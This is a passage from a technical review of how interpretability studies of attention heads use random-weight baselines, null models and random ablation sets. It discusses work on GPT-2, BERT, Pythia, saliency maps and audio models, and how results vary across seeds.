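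No random matrix passed in Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B, Pythia 12B, Llama-3.1 8B or Llama-3.1 70B. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so none of its 5,120 random matrices passed. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

The five exceptions contradict the earlier calculation for random heads, which treated the country–capital pairs as independent and put the chance of passing at about 1 in 100 million for 20 pairs. GPT-2's list has 43 pairs, which makes a chance success rarer still. If the pairs were independent, even one success among 1,200 matrices would be very unlikely.

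The most likely reason is that trained embeddings resemble one another, so a random matrix promotes similar tokens for many inputs. Some relations also have few possible answers. The "noun to pronoun" list for GPT-2 has 253 pairs but can contain only a few different pronouns. Suppose a matrix promotes the same ten tokens for every noun, and four pronouns are each the answer for at least 15% of the pairs. The matrix then passes if any of the four is among its ten tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,250, so this one relation could produce about one success in GPT-2 xl. Elhelo and Geva don't report which relations the five matrices matched, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the problem would not appear in a fully untrained model, because its embeddings are random too.

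Their random matrices lack an important bottleneck that real heads have. A real head in GPT-2 xl compresses 1,600 numbers to 64 and expands them to 1,600 again. Its combined matrix therefore has a rank of at most 64, which means that its outputs for all inputs lie in the same 64-dimensional space. As Elhelo and Geva describe them, the random matrices have the same shape as the combined matrix but independent entries, so they almost certainly have full rank.

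The bottleneck probably makes chance successes more common. Some tokens align unusually well with the 64-dimensional space, and a low-rank random head promotes them for many inputs. By a rough calculation, a token whose alignment is two standard deviations above average would reach the top ten several times as often as a typical token. The published control may therefore understate how many random heads would pass, although the effect would have to be very large to close the gap between 5 and 250. Drawing the value and output matrices separately would be an easy way to settle the question.

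Copying the standard deviation from the trained matrices, by contrast, doesn't affect the result as long as the mean is close to zero. The detector only ranks tokens, and multiplying every entry in a matrix by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. For this detector, the matrix rank and the embeddings matter more than the standard deviation.

Elhelo and Geva use the result to justify their 15% threshold. They acknowledge that the random matrices would have allowed a lower one, but say they chose 15% so that a head has to cover a substantial part of a relation. That is a reasonable definition of implementing a relation, but it rests on a judgement about what "implementing" means, which can't be derived from random matrices.

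### Untrained BERT and syntactic heads

Researchers were already using random weights to study attention heads in 2019, in work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in missing words and has no causal mask, so every word can attend to words on both sides. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of the 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT as a simple parser. They checked whether each word was grammatically linked to the other word it attended to most.

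Single heads were compared with rules based on position, such as always choosing the word two places to the left. The best head for direct objects found the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head was right 70.4% of the time, about the same as the 70.2% achieved by always choosing the next word.

Clark and colleagues used random weights only in a separate experiment on all the heads together. They trained a small classifier to predict each word's grammatical parent from standard word vectors and the attention of all 144 heads. It was right for 77% of words with the trained BERT and 30% with a BERT that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else. Always choosing the next word was right for 26%. A small network that received only the word vectors and the distances between words, with no attention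 maps, reached 58%, so it was a much harder baseline to beat than the random BERT.

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) applied a random-weight control to individual heads because earlier work had found that untrained language encoders do surprisingly well on many tasks. They used the larger BERT, which has 384 heads in 24 layers of 16. For each grammatical relation, they reported the accuracy of the best head in the trained model and the best head in a randomly initialised one, ignoring the direction of the link. The position rule in the table always picks the most common distance for each relation.

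| Relation | Best trained head | Position rule | Best untrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Object | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Subject | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Clause as subject | 48.1% | 25.9% | 22.2% |
| Adverbial clause | 26.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |

Comparing the best trained head with the best untrained head is fairer than Balogh's permutation test, because the search raises both scores equally. It also shows how high a score the search can produce by chance. The highest untrained accuracy is for clauses that act as subjects, which are rare. All the published accuracies for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably contains 27 examples of it, of which the best untrained head got 6 right. A head that guessed correctly 5% of the time would get one or two right on average. If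 384 such heads guessed independently, the best would typically get five or six.

For adjectives, the trained head beats the untrained one by 73 percentage points but beats the position rule by only 5. If random weights were the only comparison, the 73-point gap would look like strong evidence that the head recognises adjectives, but a fixed distance explains most of its accuracy. The position rule is harder to beat than untrained BERT for 14 of the 15 relations that Htut and colleagues list, all except adverbial clauses.

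In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, published the same year, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked for heads that link a verb or other key word to its participants, such as "buyer" or "goods". For each head, they took the highest attention given to a linked pair in each sentence and averaged it over 473 sentences of at most 12 tokens. Two of the 144 heads stood out because their averages, 0.201 and 0.209, were above the 99th percentile of all the heads.

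This comparison would have selected two heads in any model, because with 144 different values and the usual way of calculating percentiles, exactly two are always above the 99th. The scores are more informative. In a 12-token sentence with BERT's two special tokens added, a head with even attention would give each token about 0.07, and the two heads score about three times that. The even share is higher in shorter sentences, and taking the highest of several pairs also raises an untrained head's score, so the true margin is smaller. Kovaleva and colleagues call their results limited evidence, which seems fair.

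One study trained BERT on several language tasks, starting once from its pretrained weights and once from normally distributed random weights. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 78.6% with the pretrained start and 61.0% with the random start. This comparison measures the value of pretraining, but it doesn't show what untrained heads do, because the randomly initialised model was also trained before it was tested.

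### How studies report their comparisons

Some recent studies train several models from different seeds, which shows whether training reliably produces the same kinds of heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. In the main model, heads 1 and 4 of the first layer are previous-token heads, and heads 6 and 7 of the second are induction heads. The researchers trained three more models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, so differences between the models could come from either. Head numbers don't correspond across seeds, because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training. Such models should be compared by the number of heads of each kind in each layer, or by how the heads behave.

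*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. It follows nine versions of Pythia-14M, trained on the same data from different seeds, through all 154 published checkpoints to see whether such heads appear at similar times and in similar places. The checkpoints include step 0, before any training, so the measurements also cover nine randomly initialised models. Anyone studying heads in Pythia-14M can use these nine models as controls.

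Olsson and colleagues also followed heads through training in 34 models, and found that induction heads form during an abrupt change early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. Snapshots from before the change can serve as controls in much the same way as an untrained model, and they also show when the heads appear. The 34 models differ in architecture, though, so they aren't 34 draws from one distribution.

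The table covers only the studies discussed in this section.

| Study | Comparison for the heads | Random draws or models | Figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, single heads | Position rules | No random weights | Accuracy for each relation |
| Clark and colleagues, all heads combined | Random weights with trained embeddings | Number not stated | 30%, against 77% after training |
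| Htut and colleagues | Randomly initialised BERT and position rules | Number not stated | Best-head accuracy for 15 relations |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Other heads in the same trained model | No random weights in this comparison | 2 heads above the 99th percentile |
| Olsson and colleagues | Earlier snapshots of the same models | 34 models, including different architectures | Development of the heads during training |
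| Elhelo and Geva | Random matrices with trained embeddings | One matrix per head, no repeats stated | 0 in five models; 5 in GPT-2 xl, against 250 after training |
| *Embryology of a Language Model* | Models trained from other seeds | 3 additional models | Separate results for the other seeds |
| *Start Making Sense(s)* | Models trained from different seeds | 9 models | Development over 154 checkpoints |
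| Balogh | Randomly initialised model | Number not stated, seed 42 | 0, against 4 after training (later 3) |

Four of these studies used random weights as a baseline, but none reports how the result varies between draws. This matters least for Elhelo and Geva, because their detector scores each matrix separately, so the 1,200 random matrices for GPT-2 xl are independent trials given the trained embeddings. Balogh's 144 untrained heads, by contrast, count as a single draw.

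## Which random weights to compare with

The studies in the last section used three kinds of random weights. Balogh randomised every weight, Clark and colleagues kept BERT's trained embeddings, and Elhelo and Geva gave their random matrices the mean and spread of trained ones. None ran the same head detector on two of these kinds, so they don't show how much the choice matters. Research on other interpretability methods gives a better idea.

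### Randomised image classifiers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of this sort. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision, and researchers had often judged them by eye. The paper instead compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same architecture with random weights. If a method produces the same map for both, the map can't reflect anything the network learned.

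They randomised the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the output and randomised the trained weights block by block until the whole network was random, computing new maps at each step. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, this took 17 steps. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

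Randomising the weights substantially changed the maps from plain gradients, which measure how much the class score responds to a small change in each pixel, and from GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, a gradient variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every layer was random. The results were identical whether the random weights came from a truncated normal distribution or a uniform one.

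For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so a black background stays blank whatever the weights are. The causal mask can cause the same problem when researchers compare attention patterns. Every head gives zero attention to later tokens, so a correlation over the whole pattern makes unrelated heads look alike.

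Adebayo and colleagues also explained why an untrained network can outline objects. In a network with a single 3 × 3 convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a flat region the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at an edge whatever the filter's weights are, so the outline comes from the architecture and the image.

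*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on the images. It uses pictures with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. On these, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a good explanation and a simple outline highlight much the same pixels, so the test can't separate them. The number of heads that pass an attention threshold similarly depends on the prompts, since untrained heads that fail on long prompts can pass on short ones.

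### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them at a time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trains these autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models in five versions.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
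|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values | The model's own starting values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained matrix | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Control | A new random vector for every occurrence of every token | Trained |

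The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. In the "fuzzing" test, the language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activate the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained model and the three random-weight versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The random-weight versions were also mostly closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. Training the autoencoders for two smaller models on ten times as much text gave similar results.

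Another measure did separate trained from random weights. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, with zero meaning that the feature responds to a single token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random-weight versions.

The main results appear as graphs, but an appendix lists scores for two randomly chosen features in every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. The table gives averages calculated from those scores.

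| Version | Fuzzing score, layers 0–16 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Each fuzzing average covers only ten features, and the averages for the trained and re-randomised models differ by a little under two standard errors. The entropies differ clearly only in the later layers.

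The trained model's fuzzing score of 0.92 is excellent compared with the control's 0.51, but compared with the 0.83 from random weights, it provides little or no evidence that the features reflect learning. Both comparisons are correct, because the two nulls remove different things. The control gives a token a new vector each time it appears, so the vector doesn't identify the token. A network with random weights still gives each token a fixed vector, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an autoencoder to find it. The gap between 0.51 and 0.83 therefore comes mostly from consistent token vectors, which don't require training.

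The features support this explanation. One feature in the fully re-randomised model responds to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such a feature scores well because a language model can easily describe it. A feature in layer 20 of the trained model responds to parts of many surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and has a fuzzing score of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.64. The researchers found features with both a high fuzzing score and high entropy only in the trained model.

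The two re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did, especially in the total size of the autoencoder's activations in larger models. The researchers suspect that training changes the size of the weights, and their re-randomisation preserves the trained size. If so, a comparison with step 0 mixes the effect of weight size with the effect of what the network learned.

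Random weights don't always do this well. The researchers report that the random versions of the smallest models had relatively low fuzzing scores. They also note that earlier studies could distinguish trained from random weights in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess.

### Readable single dimensions

A study of individual dimensions in the residual stream found a much larger difference between trained and random models. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, test whether the sign of a single dimension can identify a concept such as "animal" or "currency". They score each dimension by

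score = (1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

Here p⁺ is the share of the concept's tokens for which the dimension is positive, and p⁻ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. The score is 0.5 if the dimension carries no information about the concept and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. They count a concept as discoverable if its best dimension scores at least 0.75.

| Model | Discoverable concepts, trained | Discoverable concepts, randomly initialised |
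|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 168 of 171 | 11 of 175 |

The random models all use seed 42, so we can't tell whether the 11 in Mistral is typical. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings that persist through the random layers. They say this effect is stronger in Mistral because its vocabulary is smaller. This explanation works only if the embeddings were not also randomised, because independently drawn embeddings have no similarities related to meaning.

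Chance is another possible explanation. If a dimension is positive for half the vocabulary, a score of 0.75 requires all of a concept's tokens to have the same sign. With 12 distinct tokens, about two of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would reach that score by chance, but with 50, practically none would. A small vocabulary splits more words into pieces, which could leave some concepts with few distinct tokens. Running more seeds and listing the number of distinct tokens for each concept would help decide between these explanations.

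The study includes a second null that keeps the trained weights. The researchers drew 100 random sets of 50 tokens, found the best dimension for each set, and took the 95th percentile of the scores, which was between 0.63 and 0.65 in these three models. Flipping a coin for every sign would give about 0.65, so this null accounts for the luck of searching thousands of dimensions. It doesn't test whether an untrained model would group a concept's tokens together, so the study needs random weights too.

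The researchers also reinterpreted a pattern they had noticed first, after comparing it with results from random weights. When they plotted every dimension across the layers, they saw a banded diamond lattice that looked the same for every prompt. Randomly initialised language, vision and audio models produced the lattice too. Training changed only its internal structure, making it less symmetrical and uneven in density.

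The fuzzing test and the single-dimension test give such different results mainly because they measure different things. A feature can score well on the fuzzing test by responding to one token, which features in a random network can easily do. A dimension that detects the concept "animal" must respond similarly to many different tokens, and nothing in random embeddings would make it do that. This suggests that random weights are harder for head detectors to beat when the detector counts any regular behaviour than when it requires a particular relation between different tokens.

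### Heads that work with random query and key weights

If a head behaviour is absent at initialisation and present after training, training produced it. But two studies of partly frozen transformers show that the head did not necessarily learn the behaviour in its own weights.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding and unembedding layers and left everything between them at its random starting values. These models still learned to solve many algorithmic tasks. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach on ten-digit addition. Accuracy fell from 100% with 2 layers to 24% with 8 and 23% with 16. The vectors for different tokens become more alike as a random network gets deeper, which leaves smaller differences between tokens for the trained layers to use.

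Dong and colleagues then froze smaller parts of a Llama-style transformer. In their Frozen-QK model, the query and key weights stay random while the rest of the network learns. In Frozen-MLP, only the MLPs stay random. They also built MixiT, in which each head mixes tokens in a fixed random way that doesn't depend on the text.

They tested the models on two tasks that usually require induction heads. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs, then sees one of the keys again and has to give its value. In the k-hop task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this k times.

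| Model | k-hop accuracy | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 99.99% | 100% |
| Frozen-MLP | 99.89% | 100% |
| Frozen-QK | 96.73% | 97.01% |
| MixiT | 48.58% | 11.24% |

Frozen-QK also came fairly close to the fully trained model at predicting Wikipedia text, with a log perplexity of 3.07 compared with 2.78 (lower is better). MixiT's was 3.73.

Dong and colleagues show the attention patterns of a two-layer Frozen-QK model on one retrieval example. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the previous one, and a head in the second layer attends to the correct value, as in the usual induction circuit. One example doesn't establish how many such heads form or how highly they would score on a prefix-matching test, but together with the accuracies it is good evidence that induction heads can form even when the query and key weights aren't trained.

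This is possible because an attention score depends on the vectors that enter the head as well as on its weights. As before, let W be the combined query and key matrix, so that the score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀWxⱼ. Suppose the current token is a, with vector e_a, and an earlier position follows token b. If the first layer has written Wᵀe_b into that earlier position, the score is

e_aᵀ W Wᵀ e_b = (Wᵀe_a) · (Wᵀe_b)

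This is the dot product of two vectors that have passed through the same random matrix. If the vectors have similar lengths, it is largest when a and b are the same token, so the head attends to whatever followed the earlier copy of the current token. The value weights in the first layer can learn to write Wᵀe_b, because they aren't frozen. W can be random as long as the rest of the network adapts to it. (Dong and colleagues don't say that their model uses this solution, but it shows that one exists.)

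Two ways of randomising one head would lead to opposite conclusions about such a model. If a researcher resets the induction head's query and key weights to their step-0 values, nothing changes, because training never changed those weights. The head therefore appears not to have learned the behaviour through them. If the researcher instead replaces them with a new random draw, they no longer match the rest of the network and the head stops working. The behaviour therefore depends on these particular weights, even though they were never trained.

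In an ordinary transformer, all the weights train together, so resetting one head would probably break the behaviour whether or not it is located in that head. The reset would therefore show that the changes to the head's weights are now necessary, but not that the behaviour is located there. A finding such as Balogh's shows only that training the whole network produced the behaviour.

### What each null model keeps

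The table compares six nulls by what each one keeps from the trained model. The third column gives the conclusion to draw if a null scores about as well as the trained model.

| Null model | What it keeps | Conclusion if it scores as well | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture and distribution of starting weights | The behaviour doesn't require training | Its attention may be far more even than a trained model's |
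| Step-0 checkpoint | Architecture and the model's actual starting weights | This model had the behaviour before training | One draw for each training run, and often unpublished |
| Random interior, trained embeddings | Learned relations between tokens | The embeddings and architecture are enough | The random layers are not adapted to the embeddings |
| Matched random weights | Mean and spread of each trained matrix | The size of the weights is enough, without their arrangement | Loses extreme values and relations between matrices |
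| Shuffled trained weights | Every individual value in each matrix | The values are enough, in any order | Loses relations between matrices |
| Altered inputs, trained weights | Everything the model learned | The behaviour doesn't depend on what was altered | Doesn't show whether the behaviour requires training |

A fresh initialisation and a step-0 checkpoint are draws from the same distribution if the researcher reproduces the original initialisation scheme exactly. The checkpoint's heads also correspond to those of the trained model, so researchers can follow head 5 in layer 3 throughout training and check whether the heads that ended up special already scored slightly higher at the start. Fresh initialisations don't allow this comparison, but researchers can generate as many as they need.

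Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the layers is useful when a detector might respond to similarities between tokens. For example, a head may attend from "doctor" to "physician" because their embeddings are similar. A fully random model can't be used to test for this, because its embeddings for the two words are unrelated. With trained embeddings and random layers, some heads will favour similar tokens by chance and others will avoid them, and their scores show how high a head can score from embedding similarity alone.

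Shuffling weights is less common than drawing new ones, but *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of saliency methods, lists it as another way to randomise a layer. For attention heads, shuffling should usually give much the same result as matched random weights, because each query and key entry is a sum over hundreds of weights, and such sums are close to normally distributed whatever the distribution of the individual weights. The results can differ if a few very large weights dominate the sums.

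The results of both matching and shuffling depend on which weights the researcher treats as a group. GPT-2 and Pythia store the query, key and value weights of all heads in a layer in a single matrix. If the researcher copies the spread of that entire matrix, every head gets weights of the same average size, and heads with unusually large query and key weights lose them. The researcher can avoid this by treating each head's query, key and value weights as separate groups.

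### When fresh and matched weights disagree

For head counts, the most important difference between fresh and matched weights is the spread of attention scores. This spread is about d × s², where d is the model's width and s is the standard deviation of the query and key weights, so even a moderate change in s has a large effect on the spread.

Suppose a detector counts a head as focused if its most-attended token receives at least 30% of its attention, averaged over prompts with 20 visible tokens. Suppose also that 100 of the 144 heads in a trained GPT-2 small pass, and that training raised s from 0.02 to 0.06. These figures are invented, but the rest follows from the formula.

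| Null | s | Spread of scores | Attention to the highest-scoring of 20 tokens | Focused heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | 0.02 | 0.31 | About 9% | 0 of 144 |
| Matched random weights | 0.06 | 2.8 | More than half | 144 of 144 |

All 100 focused heads look like a product of training when compared with fresh weights, and training did make them focused. But the trained model has fewer focused heads than matched weights, which are random weights of the same size, would produce. Larger weights are therefore enough to explain the focus, so the count provides no evidence that the heads learned to attend to anything in particular.

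The same change in s would hardly affect the standard induction test. A matched random head concentrates its attention, but not specifically on the right token. Its prefix-matching score still averages about 0.014, and the best of 144 heads should stay below about 0.05. Fresh and matched weights would therefore both give zero heads above a threshold of 0.3. The choice between them matters most for detectors that measure how concentrated attention is, or that give high scores for a preference for any position, and much less for detectors that specify the correct token and change its position between prompts.

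### Changing the input instead of the weights

Testing what a trained head responds to requires keeping the trained weights and changing the input, so no comparison with random weights can do it. Balogh changed the input by replacing repeated words with synonyms or unrelated words. If a head had attended to "physician" as strongly as to a second "doctor", he could have concluded that it responds to meaning rather than to identical tokens.

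Heads that seem to follow grammar need a similar control, because attending to the word at a fixed distance can explain most of their accuracy, as it did for Htut and colleagues' best head for adjectives. A researcher could build a control task by pairing other words in the same sentences at the same distances as the real adjective–noun pairs. A head that recognises adjectives and their nouns would score much better on the real pairs than on the false ones, while a head that always attends to the word at one fixed distance would score equally well on both.

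The researcher should also search all 384 heads for the best score on the false pairs, so that both scores benefit equally from the search. Scrambling the word order is simpler, but it gives the model text unlike anything in its training data, so a lower score would be harder to interpret.

### Whether untrained attention is too easy to beat

One objection applies especially to fresh initialisation. Attention in an untrained model is so close to even that almost any trained head will stand out, including one that does something quite different from what the researchers claim. *BERTology Meets Biology* dropped its random-weight null for a similar reason. The objection seems right for most published head detectors, because it is predictable that an untrained model will score about zero on them.

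But researchers can't always predict what an untrained network will do. The object outlines from Guided Backprop, the lattice in the residual stream and the single-token features all looked like signs of learning until researchers tried random weights. Chowdhury also found that the overall position bias of Qwen2 was present before training. In these cases, comparison with a randomly initialised model revealed an effect of the architecture or the input that a control on the trained model alone would have missed. Adebayo and colleagues add that an explanation that ignores the weights may still be useful for understanding the architecture, as long as people use it only for that.

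The control is therefore most useful when nobody has calculated the baseline for a new detector, and when researchers report the heads' scores as well as how many pass. If a short calculation already shows that no untrained head can pass, a trained null model is a more demanding control. Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly shuffled labels until they reproduced those labels for more than 95% of the training images. These networks had learned a great deal, but nothing about how the images relate to their real labels.

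For language models, the equivalent would be training the same architecture on documents with their words in random order. The model could still learn which words are common and which tend to recur within a document, and its weights would grow during training. Heads that attend to repeated words might well appear, but induction heads should not, because they depend on word sequences that repeat in the same order. This control would separate the effect of word order from the other effects of training far better than untrained weights can, but each seed would require a complete training run.

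## How much results vary between random draws

Finding no special heads in one untrained model is useful only if other seeds would lead to similar results. Three things can vary in such comparisons: the untrained model's starting weights, the heads researchers randomly choose to ablate, and the training run that produced the trained model. If results vary little with one of these, they may still vary a lot with the others.

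### Untrained models with different seeds

How much a detection count varies depends mostly on where the threshold lies relative to the scores of untrained heads. The table extends the earlier calculation for a threshold of three standard deviations, again assuming 144 independent heads with normally distributed scores.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average untrained score | Average number of heads that pass | Share of seeds with no such head |
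|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 4% |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

With a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations, two researchers using different seeds would often disagree about whether untrained models contain such heads. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, almost every seed gives zero such heads. The usual prefix-matching threshold of 0.3 is far beyond the last row of the table.

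Heads in the same model aren't fully independent and can pass or fail together. If the average correlation between n heads is r, the variance of the number that pass grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. In the earlier example, about 53 of 144 untrained heads would pass a test for repeated tokens at a fixed place. If the heads are independent, that count has a standard deviation of about 6, so most seeds give between 41 and 65. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation is about 17, and counts from 20 to 86 would be unsurprising.

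The head-count studies on random weights don't report a spread that could test these figures. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) report one in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, but for a different score, which compares image-recognition networks with the human brain. They used each network's activations to predict brain scans of eight people who had looked at 515 photographs. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the predictions recover the patterns that reappear when the same person sees the same photograph again. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with untrained ones from four seeds. Of the four architectures, ViT-B/16 is a transformer and the other three are convolutional networks.

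| Network | Trained | Untrained, average of four seeds | Standard deviation between seeds | Lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.727 | 0.623 | 0.059 | 0.551, 0.672 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.776 | 0.582 | 0.061 | 0.496, 0.636 |
| VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.053 | 0.498, 0.626 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.770 | 0.513 | 0.005 | 0.507, 0.519 |

Four seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. Even so, the plausible range for ViT-B/16 ends at 0.019 and the one for VGG-16 starts at 0.030, so the architectures do seem to differ in how much their scores vary between seeds. Nakamura and colleagues don't explain why.

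Every trained network scored higher than all four of its untrained versions, so the choice of seed changes the size of the gain from training but not its direction. The researchers used seed 42 for their comparisons of individual pairs, and it happened to give the lowest of the four untrained scores for both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. With that seed, training appears to raise ResNet-18's score by 0.176, compared with 0.104 using the four-seed average. Across all four architectures, the gain is 0.214 with seed 42 and 0.177 with the four-seed average.

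The stability of ViT-B/16 across seeds is encouraging for transformers, but it doesn't show that head counts are stable too. The score pools the activations of whole layers and averages the results over 112 combinations of person, hemisphere and brain region. Individual heads could vary a lot between seeds without changing this average. A result that is stable across seeds can also still depend on the input. On a second set of synthetic images, the untrained ViT matched the brain data unusually well, which the researchers attribute to an interaction between the images and the architecture.

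### Random head sets in a trained model

Researchers have measured the variation between random sets of heads, used as controls in ablation experiments on a trained model, more than the variation between randomly initialised models. A single random set is also one draw from a distribution, and the published measurements show how misleading one draw can be.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looks for induction heads in three language models with about a billion active parameters. The test text contains a pair of random tokens, A and B, and later a second A. Xu selects heads whose attention to B is at least ten times what it would be if attention were spread evenly, removes them and measures how often the model still predicts B. The control removes the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. The paper originally used one random set for each model, and an appendix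 repeats the control with eight more.

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Original random set removed | Eight more sets, average | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Lowest and highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 | 0.75%, 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 | 3.85%, 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 | 0.65%, 28.30% |

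In OLMo 1B, any of the nine random sets would have led to the same conclusion. In Pythia 1B, removing the original random set raised accuracy from about 4% to 36%, a larger increase than from removing any of the other eight. Xu tried to trace the increase to particular heads in the set, but removing only those heads didn't reproduce it, and removing the rest of the set still raised accuracy. Xu attributes the 36% mainly to chance in which heads were drawn.

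Xu concludes that one random set is enough if its effect is small and in the expected direction, and that researchers should try at least five if the effect is large or has an unexpected sign. Under this rule, the 36% result would have prompted more draws. However, a single draw can show a small effect even when the spread is large. In Pythia 1B, the seven extra sets other than the highest average about 5%, close to the intact model's 4%. A researcher who drew a typical one of those seven would have had no reason to try more.

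The rule also applies to one of the paper's main results. When Xu removed four strongly selective induction heads from OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.80% to zero. Removing four random heads lowered it to 1.30%, a large effect for a control, but the paper reports only one such set. In the later test of the lower threshold, none of the nine random sets lowered accuracy below 3.85%. The 1.30% may therefore be an unusually low draw. If so, more draws would make the four induction heads look more special.

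*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) reports an even wider spread in Ultravox, an audio model. The model receives a recording of six people speaking in turn and has to describe what one of them talks about. Das can make it describe a chosen speaker by adding a fixed bias to the attention of selected heads. A set of 29 selected heads succeeded in 38.3% of trials. Five random sets, matched to the selected set in the number of heads per layer, had success rates ranging from 0.8% to 65.0%. A comparison with only one random set could therefore make the selected heads look much better or much worse than random.

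Each of these success rates comes from 120 trials, which gives a standard error of at most 4.6 percentage points if the trials are independent. The rates on Ultravox vary far more than this error can explain. In Qwen2-Audio, the success rates for five random sets of 34 heads ranged from 13.3% to 15.8%, which is no more variation than the limited number of trials would produce.

Das gives no bootstrap interval for the difference between a selected set of heads and a random one, because a bootstrap resamples the recordings, while most of the uncertainty comes from the random choice of heads. The same problem arises with an untrained language model. Running it on 10,000 prompts instead of 100 measures that model's heads more precisely, but provides no information about models initialised with other seeds.

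Using more heads reduced the spread in success rates between random draws on Ultravox but increased it on Qwen2-Audio. On Ultravox, the spread fell from 64.2 percentage points with 29 heads to 25.8 with 71. Some reduction might be expected because differences between heads average out, but if each head contributed independently, the spread would have fallen only to about 64% of its original size. On Qwen2-Audio, it rose from 2.5 points with 34 heads to 15.8 with 66. Das offers no explanation. Perhaps 34 random heads are too few to steer Qwen2-Audio at all, since their success rates are close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, while 66 are enough for some sets to have an effect.

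Results also depend on how researchers match the random heads. On Ultravox, Das drew two sets of 100 heads freely from the same range of layers and ten that copied the exact number of heads in each layer. Both freely drawn sets steered better than eight of the other ten. Two studies that report a "random head" control may therefore be sampling from different distributions.

### The method of intervention changes the spread

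Random sets of heads can vary widely in one test and hardly at all in another on the same model. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) selected 100 heads from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways. They compared each selection with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer, and used 250 for two of the selections.

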